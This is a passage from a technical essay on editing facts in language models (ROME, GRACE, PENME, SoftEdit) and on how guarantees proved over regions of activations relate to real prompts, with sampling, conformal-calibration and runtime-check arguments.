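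Besides having zero volume, the activations that short texts produce are not close to most points of a region. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about $10^{94}$ texts of up to twenty tokens. If the region is a ball of keys with radius $r$ in 6,400 dimensions, a ball of radius $r/2$ has only $2^{-6400}$ of its volume. Even if all $10^{94}$ texts had keys in the region, less than one part in $10^{1800}$ of its volume would be within $r/2$ of any of them. The keys lie on a surface of at most 1,600 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 XL's hidden states, and a similar estimate on that surface still gives less than one part in $10^{380}$.

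A proof that the edited layer's output is right at every point of a region still holds if no prompt can produce some of those points, because it also covers the points that prompts can produce. But the region may contain hardly any reachable points, as with WARP's certified balls.

A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the edit may still work for every real prompt in the region. In the two-dimensional ROME example, the smallest ball around $k_* = (1, 0.1)$ that contains the key (0.95, 0.05) also contains a point with a strength of 0.645. If the edit needs a strength of at least 0.7 to work, the guarantee is false. But suppose that (0.95, 0.05) is the only key in the ball that any text produces. Its strength is 0.725, so the edit works for every real prompt in the region even though the guarantee is false.

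Someone who finds a counterexample usually can't tell whether it is a false alarm, because nobody has an efficient way to recover a text from a single vector. One can check the nearest known prompts, as Kezins and colleagues in effect did when they ran the classifiers on their construction set, but this settles the question only if one of those prompts actually fails.

Unreachable points can also make a repair larger than it needs to be. Suppose that an editor changes the last matrix of a model so that a safe word outscores a toxic one by $m$, starting from a tie at every activation. At a single activation $h_0$, the smallest change to the difference between the two words' weights has length $m/\|h_0\|$. To guarantee the same lead throughout a ball of radius $r$ around $h_0$, where $r < \|h_0\|$, the change $u$ must satisfy $u \cdot h_0 - r\|u\| \ge m$, and the smallest such change has length

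$$\|u\| = \frac{m}{\|h_0\| - r}$$

When $r$ is half the length of $h_0$, the repair has to be twice as large as one for $h_0$ alone. Its direction is the same, so its effect on every other activation, including those of unrelated prompts, also doubles. If the reachable activations in the ball all lie close to $h_0$, nearly all of this increase is needed only to satisfy the requirement at points that no prompt produces.

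## From a guarantee about activations to a claim about prompts

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the editor would like to claim that the model answers Rome whenever someone asks where the tower is, and answers everything else as before. A proof over a region $R$ supports that claim only as part of a longer argument:

1. The required property holds for every activation in the region.
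2. Intended prompts produce activations inside the region.
3. Unrelated prompts produce activations outside it, or in a region where the output provably stays almost the same.
4. The rest of the context doesn't undo the result further downstream.

| Premise | What a proof can establish | What remains to measure or assume |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds throughout the region | All of it, exactly, for the edited layer's output | That rounding errors are too small to matter |
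| Intended prompts land inside | Nothing, because the set of intended prompts has no formal definition | Coverage on a sample, and that later prompts resemble the sample |
| Unrelated prompts land outside or where the output is preserved | How little the output changes in the preserved region | How many unrelated prompts land in each region |
| The context doesn't undo the result | All of it if the edit is to the last matrix, usually nothing for a middle layer | The model's answers on a sample |

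The edit's failure rate is at most the sum of the rates of the possible failures. If 1% of intended prompts produce activations outside the region, and the context undoes the edit for another 2%, the edit fails on at most 3%. It may fail on fewer, since an edit like ROME's often works outside the region too.

With GRACE, the activations of unrelated prompts only have to be outside the region. ROME's edit also acts outside the region, so with ROME those activations have to be in $R_{\text{keep}}$.

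### Checking a prompt at run time

The main advantage of a region over a definition by meaning is that one run of the model is enough to determine whether a given prompt is inside. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) acknowledges that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, and trains its editor on sampled examples of prompts inside and outside the scope. Two people who disagree about whether "The most famous tower in Paris is the" belongs to the Eiffel Tower edit can still measure whether its key lies within a stated distance of $k_*$ and get the same answer.

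The check adds little computation because the model computes the key anyway. For GPT-2 XL, comparing one key with one centre takes about 6,400 multiplications, against roughly 1.5 billion to process a token. Checking an ellipsoid in whitened units takes about 41 million if we apply the whitening matrix directly, which is still only about 3% of the multiplications needed to process a token. With many stored keys, the added time becomes noticeable. Hartvigsen and colleagues timed a small T5 model while GRACE's codebook grew to about 4,500 keys, and found it 1.32 times slower than the unedited model on average. The slowdown stayed the same as the codebook grew, because the hardware compares a prompt with all the keys at once until they no longer fit in memory.

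A run-time check should raise an alarm when a prompt lies in neither $R_{\text{change}}$ nor $R_{\text{keep}}$, because no guarantee applies there. It should not raise one for every prompt outside $R_{\text{change}}$, since some prompts, such as questions about the weather, belong outside it.

Even then, most warnings may be harmless. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor for trained networks. It records which neurons are on and off together for each training input, and warns when a new input produces a pattern it hasn't recorded. In a traffic-sign test, the monitor's strictest setting flagged 32.92% of images, while the network misclassified about 3.27%. So at least nine in ten warnings were for images that the network classified correctly. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a monitor that instead stores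 each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data, so the region of activations it accepts is a box.

One option for a prompt that falls in neither region is to switch the edit off. *SAKE* (2025), an editing method that steers activations, measures a prompt's distance from the centre of the edit's examples and leaves the model unchanged if the distance is too large. The same is possible for ROME, because subtracting $s(k)(v_* - Wk_*)$ from the edited layer's output restores the original output exactly. An editor could do this at every token whose key lies outside the ball, so that the edit acts only where the guarantee applies. But a reworded question outside the ball would then get the old answer, Paris, even if the unrestricted edit would have given Rome.

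Other options are to decline to answer, to look the fact up in a database, or to ask the user to rephrase. The best option depends on whether an outdated answer or no answer does more harm.

For a single prompt, checking membership in $R_{\text{change}}$ adds little, because running the edited model to the end already shows whether it ranks Rome above Paris. Checking membership in $R_{\text{keep}}$ is more useful, because it replaces the run of the original model that we would otherwise need to see whether the edit changed the answer. For an edit in a middle layer, however, membership guarantees only that the layer's output has barely changed.

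### How many prompts a coverage claim needs

No proof can show that intended prompts land inside the region, but a random sample can limit how many miss it. Suppose that a share $m$ of intended prompts lands outside. The probability that $n$ independently drawn prompts all land inside is

$$(1-m)^n$$

For $m = 1\%$ and $n = 300$ this is about 0.049. So if 300 intended prompts all land inside, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% for the distribution they came from. In general, $n$ prompts without a miss give an upper limit of about $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. If one prompt in the sample misses, the editor can still show a miss rate below 1%, but needs 473 prompts to do it.

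If only 180 of the 300 prompts land inside, the sample shows that coverage is at least about 55%, with the same confidence. The proof does not cover the other prompts, so any number of them, from none to all, may get the new answer.

Two features of editing benchmarks weaken these figures. First, the prompts often aren't independent. A benchmark may contain ten rewordings of each of thirty questions, and if rewordings of the same question always fall on the same side of the boundary, the 300 prompts count as only thirty independent ones and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. Second, a sample drawn across many edits limits only the average miss rate across those edits. With 1,000 edits, that average could be just under 1% even if the regions for nine edits missed every intended prompt.

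### Setting the radius from a sample

The bound above assumes that the editor fixed the region before drawing the sample. With conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn a score into a decision with a known error rate, the editor can instead use the sample to choose the region's radius.

Fix the centre of the ball, draw $n$ intended prompts and sort their distances from the centre. If another prompt comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the enlarged ranking. It is therefore no greater than the $k$-th smallest of the original distances with probability at least

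$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

With 300 prompts, setting the radius to the 298th smallest distance gives 298/301, just over 99%. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on what the layer computes.

That figure is an average, however. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which builds conformal scores from a transformer's internal activations, states that the standard guarantee averages over the test distribution and the random choice of calibration examples. An editor has only one set of calibration examples, and with the 298th distance as the radius, the ball's true coverage is below 99% for about 42% of such sets. Using the largest of the 300 distances reduces that to 4.9%, the same $0.99^{300}$ as before. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a general procedure for setting this stricter kind of threshold, which keeps the error rate below a chosen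 level with a chosen confidence.

The method works for a radius because it is one number, but it doesn't extend to a shape with thousands of adjustable sides. For example, Kezins and colleagues' box for Llama contained every toxic exchange used to build it but only 23% of new ones.

Several teams have used conformal methods to recognise unusual inputs to language models. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) scores a prompt by how many neurons can be randomly switched off before the model's behaviour changes, and flags prompts whose scores are unusual for a specialised model's own domain. Its guarantee limits false alarms, which are ordinary prompts that get flagged. For an edit, a false alarm is an intended prompt that falls outside the region, so this kind of guarantee applies to coverage but not to intrusion. Limiting intrusion requires a separate sample of unrelated prompts.

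That sample may have to be very large, because most prompts have nothing to do with any given edit. Suppose 100 of every million prompts ask where the Eiffel Tower is, all of these land inside the region, and intrusion is 0.1%. About 1,000 unrelated prompts then land inside too, so ten of every eleven prompts in the region are about something else. For fewer than ten unrelated prompts per million to land inside, intrusion must be below 0.001%, and showing this by sampling would take about 300,000 unrelated prompts with none inside.

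*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that may decline to answer. An earlier method limits the probability that a model both answers and is wrong, while this paper aims to limit the probability that it is wrong given that it answers. In the example, the edit wrongly captures 0.1% of all prompts, but those make up 91% of the prompts it captures.

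### When later prompts differ from the sample

All these bounds require the calibration examples and the later inputs to come from the same distribution. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies conformal detection to the internal states of language model agents, sets out this condition.

The miss rate can rise when users change their habits. Suppose it was 1%, and then a tenth of users start pasting a long conversation before their question. If none of those prompts lands inside the region, the overall miss rate rises to almost 11%. We can bound the increase if we know how far behaviour can shift. For example, if no kind of prompt becomes more than five times as common, the miss rate can't exceed five times its old value. But the factor of five is an assumption about users, so it is safer to draw fresh prompts from the logs at intervals and measure coverage again. Someone has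 to decide which of the logged prompts are intended, but the rest of the measurement is automatic.

A sampling bound gives almost no protection against prompts chosen to defeat the edit. If 1% of intended prompts miss the region $R$, a person who tries 300 random wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that misses, and can then use it every time. The proof over the region still holds, because it covers every activation in $R$, however unlikely. So an attacker has to find a wording whose activation falls outside $R$ or rely on the context to undo the edit. An attacker can also look for an unrelated question whose activation falls inside $R$.

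Paraphrases from a single language model are a subtler problem, because they look like a varied sample. *BalancEdit* (2025) suggests that the model being edited can write the rewording that helps set the radius. This is convenient, but a bound from 300 such paraphrases applies only to that model's way of paraphrasing. If the model always keeps the words "Eiffel Tower", the sample contains no prompts that rename the subject, and those were the prompts whose keys moved furthest in Yan and colleagues' tests. The bound would be valid for the model's paraphrases but would not cover a prompt that calls the tower "Gustave's iron lady".

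A better design is to sample prompts separately from user logs, human writers and several models, and to report the coverage for each source. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* describes the conformal version, which calibrates within each class so that each has its own guarantee. This requires a few hundred prompts per class.

### Choosing the radius

Increasing the radius never lowers coverage or intrusion, and it makes the property harder to prove because the property must hold at more points. So if the smallest radius that gives the coverage we want allows too much intrusion, or is too large for us to prove the property, no radius is suitable.

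Suppose a ROME edit has strength 1 at the center of a ball, and its strength changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. If the guarantee requires a strength of at least 0.8, the radius can't exceed 2. If a ball needs radius 3 to contain 95% of the intended keys, no ball can meet both the strength and coverage requirements. The editor could accept lower coverage at radius 2, or require a strength of only 0.7, which is provable up to radius 3 but may not be enough to make the model output "Rome". An ellipsoid fitted to the covariance of ordinary keys might also contain more intended keys at the same guaranteed strength.

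Sometimes no radius can separate an edited prompt's paraphrases from irrelevant prompts, regardless of what can be proved. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, compared each edited prompt with a paraphrase and with an irrelevant prompt that shared many of its words. For example, "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can lie closer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" than "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" does, so any ball around the Pittsburgh prompt that includes the paraphrase also includes the Portsmouth prompt. In the second layer, the irrelevant prompt was closer than the paraphrase in 46% of test cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7b and 10% for GPT2-XL.

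In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) show the trade-off with thousands of edits. Their method, SoftEdit, stores a weight change for each edited question and applies it when a new question is close enough to the stored one. It measures closeness with a separate sentence encoder, a small network that turns a sentence into a vector. They set the distance limit at different percentiles of the distances among stored questions.

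| Distance limit | Llama-3.1-8B: rewordings answered correctly | Llama-3.1-8B: unrelated answers unchanged | Mistral-7B: rewordings answered correctly | Mistral-7B: unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 17% | 81% | 10% | 80% |
| 10th percentile | 69% | 75% | 71% | 77% |
| 50th percentile | 91% | 70% | 92% | 61% |
| Tuned automatically | 94% | 76% | 95% | 69% |

Even under the strictest limit, about a fifth of the unrelated answers changed. One reason may be that Llama had 8,326 stored edits and Mistral 7,782, so the total could become large even if each ball captured only a few unrelated questions.

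The automatic setting picks the lowest percentile at which reworded versions of the stored questions still retrieve the right edit. It beats the 50th percentile in both columns for both models. A change of radius alone could hardly achieve this, since a larger ball contains everything a smaller one does, so some other part of the system probably contributed. SoftEdit also uses a small language model to judge whether the new question is a paraphrase of the stored one, which could allow a larger radius without as much intrusion. Such a judge improves the results, but it decides by meaning again, and the region no longer has a simple geometric description.

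### One large ball, many small balls or learned keys

An editor who can't find a suitable radius for one ball can use several small balls, each around a different rewording. The property is easier to prove on each small ball, and together the balls can follow an irregular cluster of prompts without covering the gaps in it. But each new ball adds intrusion, and a new wording may still fall between the balls. The number of balls also grows quickly. Rizwan and colleagues report that GRACE needed 1,682 entries for 300 CounterFact edits, more than five per edit.

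Their own method, PENME, learns a better space in which to draw the balls. A small two-layer network $g$ takes an activation from an early layer and maps it to a new vector. Its training pulls paraphrases towards the edited prompt and pushes irrelevant prompts and other edits away. Each edit then gets one ball in the new space. If $x_i$ is the edited prompt's new vector and the $p_{ij}$ are those of its training paraphrases, the radius is

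$$\delta_i = \max_j \|x_i - p_{ij}\| + \tau$$

The margin $\tau$ is there because unseen paraphrases generally lie further out than the training paraphrases do on average. Unseen irrelevant prompts generally lie closer in than the nearest irrelevant training prompt. So a radius that separates the training prompts perfectly may still exclude new paraphrases and include new irrelevant prompts.

The new space removes much of the lexical problem. The share of test cases in which the irrelevant prompt was closer than the paraphrase fell from 46% to 6.4% in T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% in GPT2-XL and from 11% to 0% in Llama-2-7b.

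PENME also makes the proof trivial. In the main tests, each entry stores the corrected answer as text, and the system returns that text whenever a prompt falls inside the ball. The property therefore holds throughout the region by construction, and the context can't undo it because the rest of the model doesn't affect the output. How good the guarantee is depends entirely on how well the network $g$ identifies which prompts belong together.

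Rizwan and colleagues tested how well that decision transfers. They trained one version of $g$ on the edits under test. They trained another on 2,000 different CounterFact edits and then kept that version fixed. The test edits came from CounterFact and from zsRE, a question-answering dataset.

| Test edits and model | Paraphrases: trained on test edits | Paraphrases: trained on other edits | Unrelated outputs unchanged: trained on test edits | Unrelated outputs unchanged: trained on other edits |
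|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Llama-2-7b | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| CounterFact, GPT2-XL | 87.5% | 76.8% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| zsRE, Llama-2-7b | 96.6% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 71.6% |
| zsRE, GPT2-XL | 94.0% | 76.8% | 95.7% | 73.3% |

On new edits from the same dataset, the learned space lost about ten points on paraphrases and none on unrelated prompts. On a different dataset, zsRE, it did worse on both, even though zsRE's unrelated questions have little in common with the edits and should be easier to exclude. Rizwan and colleagues describe the transfer as robust, but the drop matters more for a guarantee, because coverage measured on one kind of prompt poorly predicted coverage on another. Retraining $g$ also moves every key and prompt, so the editor must measure coverage and intrusion again.

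SoftEdit's separate sentence encoder creates another difficulty, because two questions with nearly the same sentence vector can have quite different activations in the edited model. A ball of sentence vectors therefore determines when the edit switches on but puts no useful limit on the activation that the edited matrix receives, so a proof over the ball can't establish what the model will answer.

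### Comparison with a finite list of prompts

If we shrink the balls to points, we are left with something close to a finite list of prompts. The editor can then run the edited model on every prompt in the list to see what it answers, including any effect the context has downstream, without needing a region or a proof about one. This gives certainty only about the prompts on the list.

The lack of a guarantee for prompts outside the list matters most when the editor used the list to make the edit. In *WARP*, all 800 protected Yelp reviews kept their labels after the repair of DistilBERT, but 8.6% of 2,000 other Yelp reviews did not. If the 800 had been a fresh random sample, the result would have shown with 95% confidence that the rate of changed labels was below 0.4%. But Hsu and colleagues used those reviews as constraints on the repair, so the result doesn't support that bound.

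Testing an edited model on a fresh list of prompts is a serious alternative to proving a guarantee over a region of activations. If an editor draws 300 new intended prompts and the edited model answers all of them correctly, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This tests the model's answers directly, so it covers both whether the activations land in the region and the effect of context, while coverage only describes activations. For a stable population of users and a question with a known answer, the test is simpler and stronger than measuring coverage and adding a proof.

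Proving a guarantee over a region is worth the extra work when the population of prompts isn't stable or when someone needs a guarantee for one particular prompt. Ten thousand correct answers don't guarantee that the next will be correct, especially if the prompt's author wants the edit to fail. If that prompt's key lies in the ball, the edited layer's output is within the proved limits, whoever wrote the prompt and however unusual it is.
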